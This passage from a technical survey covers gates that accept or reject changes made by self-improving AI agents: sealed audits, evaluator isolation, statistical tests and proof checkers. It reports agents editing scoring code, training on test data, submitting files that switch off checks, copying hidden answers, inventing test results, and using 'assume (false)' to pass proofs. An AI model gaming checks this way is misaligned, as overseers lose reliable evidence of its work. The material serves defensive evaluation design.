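3. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same set of hidden cases, several times each if necessary, and calculates an average score for each program.
4. It accepts the candidate if its average is no more than a set margin below the incumbent's.
5. If it rejects the candidate, it keeps the old program and the old tests. Either way, it tells the agent only whether it accepted the change.

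The margin is the larger of a fixed minimum and a fixed percentage of the incumbent's score. With a minimum of 0.5 points and a percentage of 5%, an incumbent that scores 20 has a margin of 1 point, so a candidate needs at least 19. This prevents small random differences from blocking harmless changes, but also lets through small losses, which can add up over many rounds.

SEAL depends on four conditions:

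- The system, not the agent, fixes the audit, so the agent can't choose easy cases.
- The agent can't see the cases or scores, so it can't fit its program to them.
- The agent receives only a yes or no, so the audit score is less likely to become a new target.
- A rejected candidate doesn't enter the next round, so later changes can't build on it.

The audit cases are also separate from the games the researchers used to measure final performance, so those games still work as a holdout.

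### How much the sealing adds

The researchers compared SEAL with several other gates on Breakout, running each gate three times with each of six models. The table shows each gate's results averaged across the models.

| Gate | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The candidate must beat a trivial program | 6.1 |
| The agent's own tests decide, and rejected changes are undone | 9.6 |
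| SEAL | 21.5 |
| SEAL's audit, with its scores shown to the agent | 15.4 |

The fourth row covers only five models because the runs with Kimi-K2.5 exceeded the time limit. For comparison, a human player scores 30.5.

Requiring stricter tests didn't help, probably because an agent can make its tests harder on cases that barely matter. Requiring the candidate to beat a trivial program didn't help either, because a program can do that and still be much worse than the incumbent. SEAL compares the candidate with the incumbent directly, and it scored higher than using no gate with all six models. Individual runs varied widely, though. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with SEAL, but its best and worst runs were 52 points apart.

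Showing the audit scores to the agent lowered the result for five models and made no difference for the sixth. Much of the drop in the average comes from Doubao, whose score fell from 35.1 to 12.7. Without Doubao, the averages are 18.8 with hidden scores and 15.9 with visible ones. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain. The experiment didn't test the effect of showing agents the audit cases.

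The gates in this comparison didn't all receive the same number of proposals, so some may have done better simply because the agent had more chances to improve. A smaller comparison with four models gave every gate the same number:

| Gate | Average final score | Average loss from the best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Agent's own tests, with rejected changes undone | 13.9 | 0.5 |
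| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

All three reached similar best scores, but the agents without a gate later lost much of their progress. The gate based on the agent's own tests achieved about four-fifths of SEAL's improvement over no gate, so most of the benefit here seems to come from being able to reject a change and keep the old version, with the outside audit adding less. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gate based on the agent's own tests scored slightly higher than SEAL, 16.4 to 16.2.

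This result conflicts with the larger comparison, where the agent's own tests did barely better than no gate. With so few runs, we can't tell which result is more typical. The evidence that SEAL beats no gate is much stronger than the evidence that it beats a self-written test suite with a reliable undo.

SEAL's advantage over no gate also appeared in other games. Across 12 combinations of four models and three games, it raised the final score in nine, tied in two and lowered it slightly in one. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without SEAL, so there was no good play for the gate to protect.

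An external audit can also select the wrong version. In a longer Breakout run, SEAL accepted a second program because it scored 14.2 on the audit, compared with 12.7 for the first. But in the separate games that measured real performance, the second program scored 13.8 and the first 17.6. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit, so the worse program stayed in place. An archive would have preserved the better program, but the audit would still have ranked it second.

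The gate had applied its rule correctly. A limited set of audit games can favour the wrong program by chance, or because the games differ from those the program will face later. Sealing the audit prevents the agent from exploiting such errors, but it doesn't remove them.

### One web page and three gates

SEAL replaces one kind of test with another, whereas the pilot experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* compares measured results with opinions about the work. In its main task, an agent edited a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to get more people to sign up. The researchers kept the agent, tools and task the same and changed only the gate, which relied on the agent's own claim, a stronger model's verdict or the measured number of sign-ups. The stronger model could read the complete files and was instructed to demand evidence, reject by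 default and watch for decoration that could drive visitors away.

A program simulated the site's visitors. It calculated the probability of signing up from four features of the page: whether it had a clear sign-up button, how large it was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. It applied this probability to the same group of visitors in every round, using the same random numbers, so any change in sign-ups came from the page rather than chance.

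Each gate had three runs of six rounds, so it judged 18 changes in total. The original page produced 33.3 sign-ups on average.

| Gate | Changes accepted | Share of these that were harmful | Real gains rejected | Best average reached | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 18 | 56% | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 44% | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0% | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

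In one run, the agent's own claim that a change helped decided whether the change was accepted, and the agent lost some of its early gains. Removing two unnecessary steps raised sign-ups from 33 to 47. A clearer headline and button raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a named testimonial. These are common marketing techniques, but together they reduced sign-ups to 91.

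The stronger model rejected more of the harmful changes but made similar mistakes. It accepted a decorated section with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23, and a short piece of customer praise, which reduced them by 10. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it judged that they had broken some links. It could measure the page's length and count its steps, but the files didn't show how strongly visitors would react to them.

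### What followed from the rules

Several of these figures follow from how the gates work. The gate based on measured sign-ups could accept only changes that raised them, so its error rate had to be 0% and its final result had to equal its best. The gate that relied on the agent's claim accepted everything, so its 56% is the share of harmful changes among the agent's proposals. The stronger model's errors are empirical findings, because no rule fixed how many harmful changes it would accept or how many good ones it would reject.

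Even apart from the measured gate's built-in advantage, the final averages are uncertain because each gate had only three runs. The measured gate's runs ended at 130, 117 and 92 sign-ups, while the run described above, which accepted everything, ended at 91. A larger experiment could rank the gates differently.

The researchers also changed their definition of an error. Their original plan counted only accepted changes that had exactly no effect on sign-ups. By that definition, all three gates had an error rate of 0%, because every bad change accepted on this task was harmful. The researchers therefore counted harmful changes as errors too, and disclosed the revision. The new definition makes more sense for a gate, but the researchers had not formally frozen the plan before the experiment, so the result is best treated as exploratory.

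The simulated visitors are a more serious limitation. The researchers chose how strongly each page feature affected sign-ups, and the stronger model had no way to learn those choices, so its difficulties were partly built into the experiment. The researchers reply that real websites have the same problem, citing research on controlled website experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. That research makes the general result believable, but the 44% figure applies only to this simulated site.

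The stronger model made no mistakes on the second task, where it could see what counted as success. The page had to meet five written requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. In an earlier version of the experiment, 17% of the changes the model accepted had been useless, but that error disappeared once the researchers stopped cutting off its input and showed it the edits and its past verdicts. By contrast, half of the changes accepted on the basis of the agent's own claims brought no progress. This task was also easier to judge than the main one, since a short program could have checked all five requirements.

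The researchers also repeated the main task with measured sign-ups as the gate, but told the agent only whether it had passed. The final average was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the scores. As in SEAL, the agent could make progress with only a yes or no. Unlike in the Atari experiment, seeing the scores didn't clearly hurt, but six rounds may be too few for an agent to learn to exploit them.

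### When the outcome measures the wrong thing

A change can improve the measured outcome and still be bad. In one round, the agent removed the step where new users confirm their email address. This raised simulated sign-ups by 7, but a business might end up with more fake or mistyped addresses. The stronger model rejected the change for that reason, and the experiment counted the rejection as one of its three missed gains, so the model's judgment was probably a little better than the table shows.

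The measured gate would have accepted the change because it counted only completed sign-ups. Keeping the agent away from the simulator couldn't have prevented this, because the agent hadn't tampered with the simulator, which had counted correctly. The designers could count only confirmed addresses or forbid any change that removes the confirmation step, but both solutions require someone to realise that confirmation matters.

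The researchers had seen the opposite problem in a real web service, where an agent worked for about six weeks without its progress being judged by outcomes. The system judged each round by whether it produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After an outside program began requiring real results, the agent immediately started releasing changes instead of writing more analyses. This was a single case without a comparison, so other causes are possible, but it explains why the researchers wanted to measure outcomes even with an imperfect number.

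### Locking the evaluator

An outside measurement is trustworthy only if the agent can't tamper with it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, METR has seen models raise their scores by changing tests or scoring code, or by finding the answer the evaluator used to check their work. The usual protection is to run the agent and the evaluator in separate environments. The evaluator can read the finished work, but the agent can't write to the evaluator's code, data or records.

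*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested such protections on agents that build machine-learning models. The code that trains a model and the code that measures its accuracy sit in the same folder, and the agent can edit both. The agent can therefore cheat by changing how the score is calculated. It can also train the model on the test data, which makes the score misleadingly high even when it is calculated correctly.

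They protected the calculation by scoring every model with an untouched copy of the evaluation code from outside the folder. They protected the data by blocking access to the test files during training. They then ran scripted attacks on both the calculation and the data in three tasks, with 120 runs per setting for each of two language models.

| Protection | Changing the score calculation succeeded | Training on test data succeeded |
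|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Outside copy of the evaluator | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one attack and did nothing against the other. So a gate that calculates its score safely can still accept an agent that has already seen the answers.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with no scripted attack, telling them only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of the runs, and none read the test data during training. Using the outside copy reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero. This follows largely from the design, because the system ignored the agent's own score and reported the trusted one, so it doesn't show that the agents stopped trying.

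The 50% rate is also hard to apply elsewhere, because the models were small and old even when the study appeared, and the test used only two agent designs. Both models had the same rate, which could mean that one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did, but the published figures don't separate the two designs. The study counted any edit to the evaluation file as a tampering attempt, so some attempts may have been careless rather than deceptive.

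Runs with the outside evaluator took about 25% to 31% longer for the ordinary agents, but full protection added only about 2% when the agent made no changes. Atinafu and Cohen think the difference came from extra rounds of evaluation and checking. They also point out that their file monitor can miss files opened by another program that the agent starts, so a stronger version would have to enforce the limits in the operating system.

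### Checking that the barrier works

Designers can test the separation instead of trusting the settings. In the sign-up experiment, the agent and the simulator ran on separate networks, and the simulator's server held a secret string. Before each run, a trusted program fetched the string to confirm that the server was working. The agent's environment then tried to fetch it, and the test passed only if this attempt failed. The first fetch was necessary because the second would also have failed if the server had crashed.

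The system also searched everything the agent produced for the secret string and would have stopped the experiment if it had found it. The string never appeared, which is good evidence that the tested routes were closed, but the researchers list others that the test didn't cover. For example, a misleading link in the shared folder might direct the simulator to the wrong file, or an agent could put instructions in a page to influence a language model that reads it.

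*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) took a collection of agent runs that people had checked for cheating and examined how much of it standard isolation methods would have prevented. Moving the evaluator into a separate environment removed most of the structural weaknesses. No isolation method fixed evaluators that accept work when something goes wrong, or tests that measure the wrong thing.

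In two reported cases, agents received full marks from a properly isolated evaluator. One agent submitted files that switched off part of the check when the evaluator used them. To prevent this, the evaluator has to take its settings from a protected copy and treat everything in the submission as untrusted. The other agent found the hidden answers on a public website and submitted them in the correct format. It passed because the answers were right. NIST describes a similar problem found by Scale AI, which also evaluates models. Blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

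A reader often can't tell from a finished answer whether the agent worked it out or copied it. On the same task, another agent solved the problem from the supplied data and also received full marks. Zheng and colleagues therefore have the surrounding system record what the agent reads, changes and submits, instead of relying on the agent's account. In their tests, this method was 96% accurate at identifying whether the agent had cheated in a run, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only the transcript. They designed the system and built the test collection themselves, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. Such a record could also have exposed the Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test results, because it would have contained no tool call matching them.

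## Accepting changes over many rounds: noise, reused tests and leaked scores

A gate can test changes on cases the agent has never seen and still accept some that don't help. Every score comes from a limited number of cases, and most agents behave a little differently on each run, so any difference between two versions' scores is partly luck. A loop that compares hundreds of versions will eventually find one that scores well by luck. The gate's verdicts alone can also leak information about a hidden test to the loop.

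### How much of a score is luck

Suppose the refund agent faces 100 stored requests and has a 60% chance of handling each one correctly, independently on every run. Its score averages 60%, with a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. If the proposer writes 20 new prompt lines that change nothing, the best of these candidates will score about 69% on average, because the highest of 20 normal draws lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. That candidate looks 9 points better than the incumbent, even though the check scored every run correctly.

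A lucky score does further damage if the gate keeps it as the score to beat. If that score is 69%, a later candidate with a true score of 65% has only about a one-in-five chance of acceptance, although it would improve the agent by 5 points. Re-evaluating the incumbent in every round avoids this, but each decision then needs two evaluations instead of one.

Wahi's loop keeps a change if the pass rate on its training cases doesn't fall. In the example above, with one run of each version, that rule would have about a one-in-four chance of keeping a change that makes the agent 5 points worse.

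Real agents can vary less between runs than the example implies. When Wahi reran an unchanged suite, the result typically changed by at most one case, compared with about seven in the example. Most cases must have had the same outcome every time. An unchanged airline agent in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* varied more, with different outcomes on 8% of 50 tasks.

However, a steady score can still be wrong. An agent that always passes the same 60 of 100 test requests will score 60% on every rerun, but another 100 requests from the same customers could easily give 55% or 65%. Reruns show only how much the agent's behaviour varies on the same requests, but the airline also needs to know how the agent will handle requests that aren't in the test.

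### What a few held-out cases can show

Wahi also hid some cases from the proposer. He split each suite once, before the loop started, and recorded only the pass rate on the held-out part. His largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. After one round of optimisation, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. He considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

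The two percentages look similar, but the evidence behind them differs in strength. On 19 cases, 10.5 points is a net gain of two cases. A net gain of one case would have been 5.3 points, and three would have been 15.8. The result fits a real improvement, but that improvement could be much smaller than 10.5 points.

Wahi's other holdouts had four to eight cases, so each case changed the score by 12 to 25 percentage points. An agent that passes eight out of eight could still fail on up to 31% of all cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. Wahi's system raises a warning when the training score improves and the held-out score doesn't. If a change fixes one case in ten and breaks none, an eight-case holdout has a 43% chance of containing no fixed case, so the warning would often be false. He calls these small holdouts a smoke alarm rather than a measurement, but they seem too small even to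 give reliable warnings.

The experiments in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* show why designers want a holdout anyway. When a perfect verifier chose among eight versions of the airline agent, the version it chose scored 20 points higher on the training tasks than on the 20 held-out ones. The gap wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08) and didn't appear in a second set of tasks. It may also have arisen because the held-out tasks were harder.

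### Comparing versions on the same cases

A gate can compare two versions more precisely on a limited set of cases by running both versions on every case. Suppose both versions of the refund agent pass 57 of 100 requests and both fail 31. The candidate alone passes nine, and the incumbent alone passes three, so the candidate scores 66% and the incumbent 60%. The 88 requests on which the versions agree add no noise to the comparison, so the difference of 6 points has a standard error of 3.4 points. If each version had been run on a separate set of 100 requests, the standard error would have been 6.8 points.

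Pairing therefore helps as much here as testing four times as many cases would, and it requires no extra cases. The result is still inconclusive, because a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 12 throws about 7% of the time.

Repeated runs help less than they seem to, because they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of test cases. Running each version four times halves only the error from the agent's own randomness. For the same amount of compute, running 400 different cases once is better than running 100 cases four times, if that many cases are available.

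Either way, evaluation can use most of the tokens. Wahi measured about 45 million tokens for running his 100-case test suite and about 15,000 for diagnosing failures, drafting a change and grading it. These figures come from one run, but in a loop like his, doubling the evaluation nearly doubles the tokens used per round.

A stricter gate demands that the gain exceed what luck could plausibly produce. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a rule for fresh paired cases. The gate accepts a candidate only if

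average gain > required gain + allowance + √(2 × ln(1/δ) / m)

where m is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted risk of a false accept. The allowance covers any mismatch between the test and real use. With δ at 5% and the other two terms at zero, a candidate has to look 24 points better on 100 pairs, 7.7 points better on 1,000, or 2.4 points better on 10,000.

Adding test cases can't replace the allowance. Lu describes a test that always favours the candidate even though the candidate is worse in use, so each added case strengthens the wrong conclusion. Designers have to justify the allowance with evidence from outside the test.

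The rule also needs many test pairs because it assumes nothing about how much the two versions differ. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of pairs such a test needs. Under that formula, the gate would need about 9,600 pairs to accept a real gain of 5 points 95% of the time. If the versions disagree on only 12% of cases, as in the refund example, a normal approximation reduces the number to about 500. The approximation gives a rougher guarantee, and 500 pairs is still about 26 times the size of Wahi's largest holdout.

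### Stopping early

These calculations assume that the designer fixes the number of cases in advance. If a gate checks after every case and accepts as soon as the result looks convincing, its real error rate is higher than the stated one, because each check is another chance to accept a change on a lucky result. But designers may want to stop early when each case costs money.

Anytime-valid tests allow it by treating the evidence as a bet. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, bets a fraction of its current wealth that the candidate will do better:

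new wealth = old wealth × (1 + fraction × result)

The result is 1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 otherwise. If the candidate is no better, the bet is fair at best, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. The gate can therefore accept a candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and keep the risk of accepting one that is no better to 5%.

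When each bet is half the current wealth, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Eight wins without a loss bring it to 25.6, which is enough to accept the change. The nine wins and three losses in the refund example bring it to only 4.8, so the gate would continue testing or keep the incumbent.

### An error budget for the whole loop

A 5% risk per test is still too high for a long loop. If a proposer submits 50 changes that do nothing and each gets a fresh test, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass.

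Wu and colleagues limit the risk for the whole run. Their statistical Gödel machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea that a change needs justification, but accepts strong statistical evidence of a gain in place of a proof. Before each test, the gate freezes the candidate and reserves part of a fixed error budget, which it never gets back, even if the candidate fails. One of their schedules gives test number k a risk of

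budget / (k × (k + 1))

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run. The chance that the loop ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement therefore stays below 5%, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

Later candidates need much more evidence. In the betting test, the required wealth rises from 40 in the first round to 2,200 in the tenth. In one of the paper's simulations, a test of up to 512 cases accepted a modest real improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth round. No test at that level with at most 512 cases could have accepted it more than 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if each test can yield only a limited amount of evidence, such a loop will eventually stop accepting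 changes.

Their experiments show that strict testing can help, but they give little support for the shared budget itself. In one experiment, a loop adjusted a program for numerical integration over 40 rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole run 2,000 times. A gate that used only eight pairs accepted at least one change without a gain in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate never accepted such a change, and its final program solved 77.7% of its tasks, compared with 75.8% for the eight-pair gate, but it needed 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. A gate that applied an ordinary 5% risk to every test also made no mistakes and reached the same result with slightly fewer evaluations. When the tasks demanded more precise answers, even the eight-pair gate made no mistakes, so the extra testing had no benefit.

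They also ran two rounds with an image classifier. In 25,000 test draws, the first candidate was right and its parent wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on the test draws it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the gate kept the incumbent. Each test took about half a minute, while training the three candidates in a round took about 70 minutes. Strict testing is much more practical there than in Wahi's loop, where testing uses nearly all the resources.

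### Small losses that add up

Some gates instead accept a candidate that scores slightly worse than the incumbent. SEAL, the sealed audit in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, allows a small drop because of noise. A margin like this also lets through changes made for reasons other than the score, such as simplifying the code.

The danger comes from the moving baseline. Each accepted candidate becomes the incumbent, and the next candidate may fall below that new, lower score. If a loop uses a 5% tolerance fully ten times, the agent keeps

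0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

or 60% of its original score, although every single decision followed the rule. Noise makes the limit softer still, because a candidate exactly at the edge of the margin passes about half the time.

Wu and colleagues cite Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon, who studied this problem in 2021 for updates to medical prediction software and called it bio-creep.

Ten full losses in a row are unlikely if proposals are slightly better as often as they are slightly worse. SEAL's agents ended only a little below their best scores. The risk is greater when something else pushes all changes in one direction. For example, a loop that also selects for lower running costs might repeatedly give up a little accuracy for a shorter prompt. To keep these losses from adding up, the gate can also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the best version so far. The total loss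 then can't exceed one margin, apart from measurement error, but the designer has to keep the reference version and sometimes run it again.

### How a hidden test set wears out

The tests described so far use fresh cases each time, but most loops reuse the same cases because writing new ones is expensive. Hiding the cases isn't enough if the verdicts influence what the proposer tries next.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack on competition leaderboards that shows how this can happen. For example, a gate might test programs on 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions and reveal only whether each program got more than half of them right. The proposer submits 50 programs that compute their answers arbitrarily from the letters of each question. The answers are no better than coin flips, but each program always gives the same answer to the same question. The proposer then reverses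 the answers of the programs that scored below half and combines all 50 programs by majority vote. The combined program will get about 57% of the hidden questions right, but only 50% of new ones.

The same effect can occur without such a plan. A loop that keeps arbitrary changes that happen to help on the hidden cases slowly fits the agent to those cases.

There is a limit to how far this can go. For a single program chosen in advance, the probability that its score on n random cases differs from its true value by more than t is at most

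2 × e^(−2nt²)

Now let the proposer receive k yes-or-no answers. With its own random choices fixed in advance, its behaviour depends only on those answers. There are 2^k possible sequences of answers, so it can end up with at most 2^k different programs. The probability that any of them has a misleading score is at most 2^k times the figure above. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

error ≤ √((k × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

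For 50 rounds, 1,000 cases and a δ of 0.05, the limit is about 14 points. The attack above gains 7 points, about half the limit, so the formula doesn't greatly overstate the possible gain.

An exact score reveals much more than a yes or no. A test with 1,000 cases has 1,001 possible scores, so each round multiplies the number of possible programs by 1,001 instead of 2. The table shows the limits in percentage points, with δ at 0.05.

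| Hidden cases | A single use | After 50 yes-or-no answers | After 50 exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 44 | No useful limit |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 14 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 15 |

These are worst cases, and a proposer that isn't trying to decode the test will probably do much less damage. The difference between the last two columns fits the earlier finding that SEAL's agents did worse when they could see the audit scores.

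Reusing a large set can still be better than dividing it. If 50,000 cases are split evenly across 50 rounds, each round has 1,000 new cases and a limit of 6.2 points. Using all 50,000 in every round, with only yes-or-no answers, lowers the limit to 2.0 points, but each round then runs 50 times as many cases.

Lu applies this concern to SEAL, arguing that a hidden audit needs its own proof of validity if the gate reuses it. In his counterexample, the hidden test is one task drawn from a set, and each candidate can pass only one task, a different one for each candidate. With 20 tasks, the first candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If the first ten fail, the eleventh has a 10% chance, and if 19 fail, the last one is certain to pass.

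The example proves that hiding a test doesn't keep the risk constant from round to round. The risk over the whole run is less alarming, because the chance of a pass within five rounds is 25%, the sum of five separate 5% risks, which an error budget would already have allowed for. The problem is more serious when candidates depend on earlier verdicts, as in the leaderboard attack. The formula above covers that case, but its limit is too loose to be useful for a small audit like SEAL's. SEAL's good results are evidence that its agents didn't exploit the audit in ten rounds, but they don't guarantee the same for longer runs.

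### Answering less often

Two methods from 2015 keep a hidden test set useful for longer by revealing less about it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which a program measures each result on both the visible training cases and the hidden ones. If the two values roughly agree, the program returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden cases. If they disagree, it returns the hidden value with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The comparison also includes noise, so that nobody can work out the hidden value from the point at which the answers change. The program can check a very large number of results this way, as long as only a limited number of them expose overfitting.

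Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. The competitor therefore learns very little from most submissions. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and the error shrinks slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of cases.

A gate can require a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, without publishing any score. If the incumbent passes 60% of the hidden cases and each accepted change must add at least 5 points on those same cases, the gate can accept at most eight changes. This allows far fewer sequences of answers, which lowers the limit for 1,000 cases and 50 rounds from 14 points to 11. But the gate also rejects every improvement smaller than 5 points.

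### A test on self-improving agents

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a gate called TRUST. The gate uses paired cases, a betting test that can stop early, a margin for small losses and a correction for reused cases. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. This lets it become less strict as it accepts more changes. If it divides a budget of 30% equally over 30 rounds, the first candidate must reach a wealth of 100 in the betting test, but after two acceptances the next needs only about 33.

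The researchers tested it on agents that answered questions about texts or solved programming problems and could edit their own prompts, memory and workflow. They used three benchmarks and two language models, with 30 rounds and five runs for each combination. The gates chose changes using 200 cases, and the researchers measured the results on 300 others. The greedy gate accepted any candidate with a higher score. PACE, an earlier method, uses a betting test that limits the risk in each round separately. The table shows averages over the six combinations.

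| Gate | Final gain in points | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The statistical Gödel machine accepted only three changes in all its runs, and a second version accepted none. This isn't surprising, because a distribution-free bound on 200 cases requires a measured gain of about 17 points at the 5% level, even before the gate divides its error budget among the rounds.

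The greedy gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST and beat it in two of the six combinations, even though almost half of the changes it accepted brought no gain. It accepted many more of the real improvements than TRUST did, and these made up for most of the damage. Its progress was less steady, with an average drop of 5.0 points from an earlier peak, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. That difference matters most if customers use the agent while it is changing. The error rates are approximate, since it is hard to tell reliably from 300 cases whether a small change helped.

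TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it ensures only that changes that lower the agent's score by 10 points or more will make up at most 30% of accepted changes on average. It also assumes that when a candidate is unacceptably bad, reused cases overstate its performance by no more than about 2 points beyond the permitted loss. Gao, Qi and Cui acknowledge that they cannot determine the right correction from data. In one combination, 23.3% of accepted changes were useless without the correction, and none were with a correction three times as strong as the standard setting.

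The worst-case formula gives a limit of 25 points for 200 cases and 30 yes-or-no answers. TRUST's proposer may use the full record of earlier rounds, which contains far more information than 30 such answers. Assuming 2 points may be realistic for a proposer that is only trying to fix failures, but it wouldn't protect the gate from one that was searching the record for clues about the test.

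## Proofs as the check, and what no automatic check can guarantee

A statistical test estimates how well a change will perform on cases like those in the sample. A proof covers every case its statement describes, including cases nobody has thought of, and a false claim can't pass by luck. A gate that accepts only proved improvements would therefore avoid both noise and test sets that have become unreliable through reuse. But someone first has to define "improvement" in a formal language, and many real improvements have no proof that anyone could find.

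### How the Gödel machine checks a rewrite

The Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that switching now has higher utility than carrying on with the current program. It can build the proof only with a short list of instructions that Schmidhuber gives it. One adds an axiom, another applies a rule of logic to earlier lines, and another records something the machine has just read from its own memory. Every line follows from the axioms or from an observation, so the final check is simple. A small built-in routine, which alone can start the rewrite, checks whether the last line states the required claim and whether there is still time to switch at the moment named in that line.

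Some rewrites are easy to prove worthwhile. If a quick edit doubles the speed of one of the machine's own subroutines, the machine can prove that the edit is worthwhile without calculating the utility of making the edit or of leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version, which accepts a rewrite once the machine has proved that the rewrite does no harm. Because each accepted rewrite provably loses nothing, small losses can't add up as they can when a check on measured scores allows a margin.

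A proof about a new prompt line for the refund agent would be much harder, because it would need axioms about how the language model responds to the line and how customers respond to the agent. Schmidhuber's axioms may state only that the environment follows one of a known set of probability distributions, but they still have to be strong enough to prove something about this particular line. In 2006 he noted in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical Gödel machine existed yet.

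The axioms also define the goal, so a mistake in them affects every proof. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input arrives. If that input meant a completed refund and no axiom rewarded asking for confirmation, the machine might correctly prove that it should skip the confirmation, and the airline's harmful prompt line would then have a valid proof. The guarantee also assumes that the axioms don't contradict one another. If they do, the machine can prove anything, including that any rewrite is useful.

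### What a modern proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, and a small program inside it, the kernel, checks every step. Verus similarly checks proofs about programs written in the programming language Rust. A verified program has three parts: a specification of what the program should do, the code itself, and a proof that the code meets the specification (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024, *AlphaVerus*).

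One of their examples is a function that removes duplicates from a sorted list of numbers. The specification requires that

- each number in the result is larger than the one before it
- every number in the result also appears in the original list
- every number in the original list also appears in the result.

If Verus accepts the function, these conditions hold for every sorted list, whereas a test suite can try only some of those lists. But Verus doesn't check whether the conditions are right. If the writer forgets the last condition, a function that always returns an empty list passes. Likewise, the refund function that always paid zero passed a weak set of property tests, and proving those properties wouldn't have exposed it either.

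### A loop that learned to skip its proofs

AlphaVerus is a self-improvement loop that uses a proof checker to help decide what to accept. It translates programs from Dafny, an older language for verified code, into Rust code for Verus. A language model writes many translations of each program, including the specification, and the system uses error messages from Verus to search for repairs. Successful translations become examples in the prompts for later rounds, so the system improves without changing the model's weights.

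Verus also accepts the statement "assume (false)", which programmers use while debugging. It makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, so any program passes. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the loop on 100 programs with Verus as the only check. At first the model used the statement in one program, but that program then served as an example, and soon the model was using the statement in all its programs. The number of programs that passed kept growing, but the number of correct translations levelled off.

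Banning the statement stops this trick but not others. The model also left gaps in its specifications and found a rarely used setting that allows code to loop forever, which lets a function avoid returning a wrong result by never returning.

The full system therefore has three filters besides Verus. A list of text patterns catches known tricks. A language model compares each translation with the original program and rejects it if enough of its verdicts are negative. Another model makes 32 attempts to satisfy the specification with something trivial, such as an empty list. If Verus accepts any of them, the specification is too weak, but if it rejects them all, the specification could still be wrong. The comparison step is a learned judge, with all the weaknesses of one. Verus checks whether the code meets the specification, but a model still has to decide whether the specification matches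 what was intended.

With the filters in place, the loop translated about 45% of 562 programs. Aggarwal and colleagues then tested the collected examples on 85 functions whose specifications people had written. Llama 3.1 70B solved 32.9% of them with the examples and the repair search, compared with 11.8% with ordinary prompting. It had at least 256 attempts at each function. Allowing that many attempts is fairly realistic, because Verus could also identify a working attempt in real use.

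### Passing Lean without a proof

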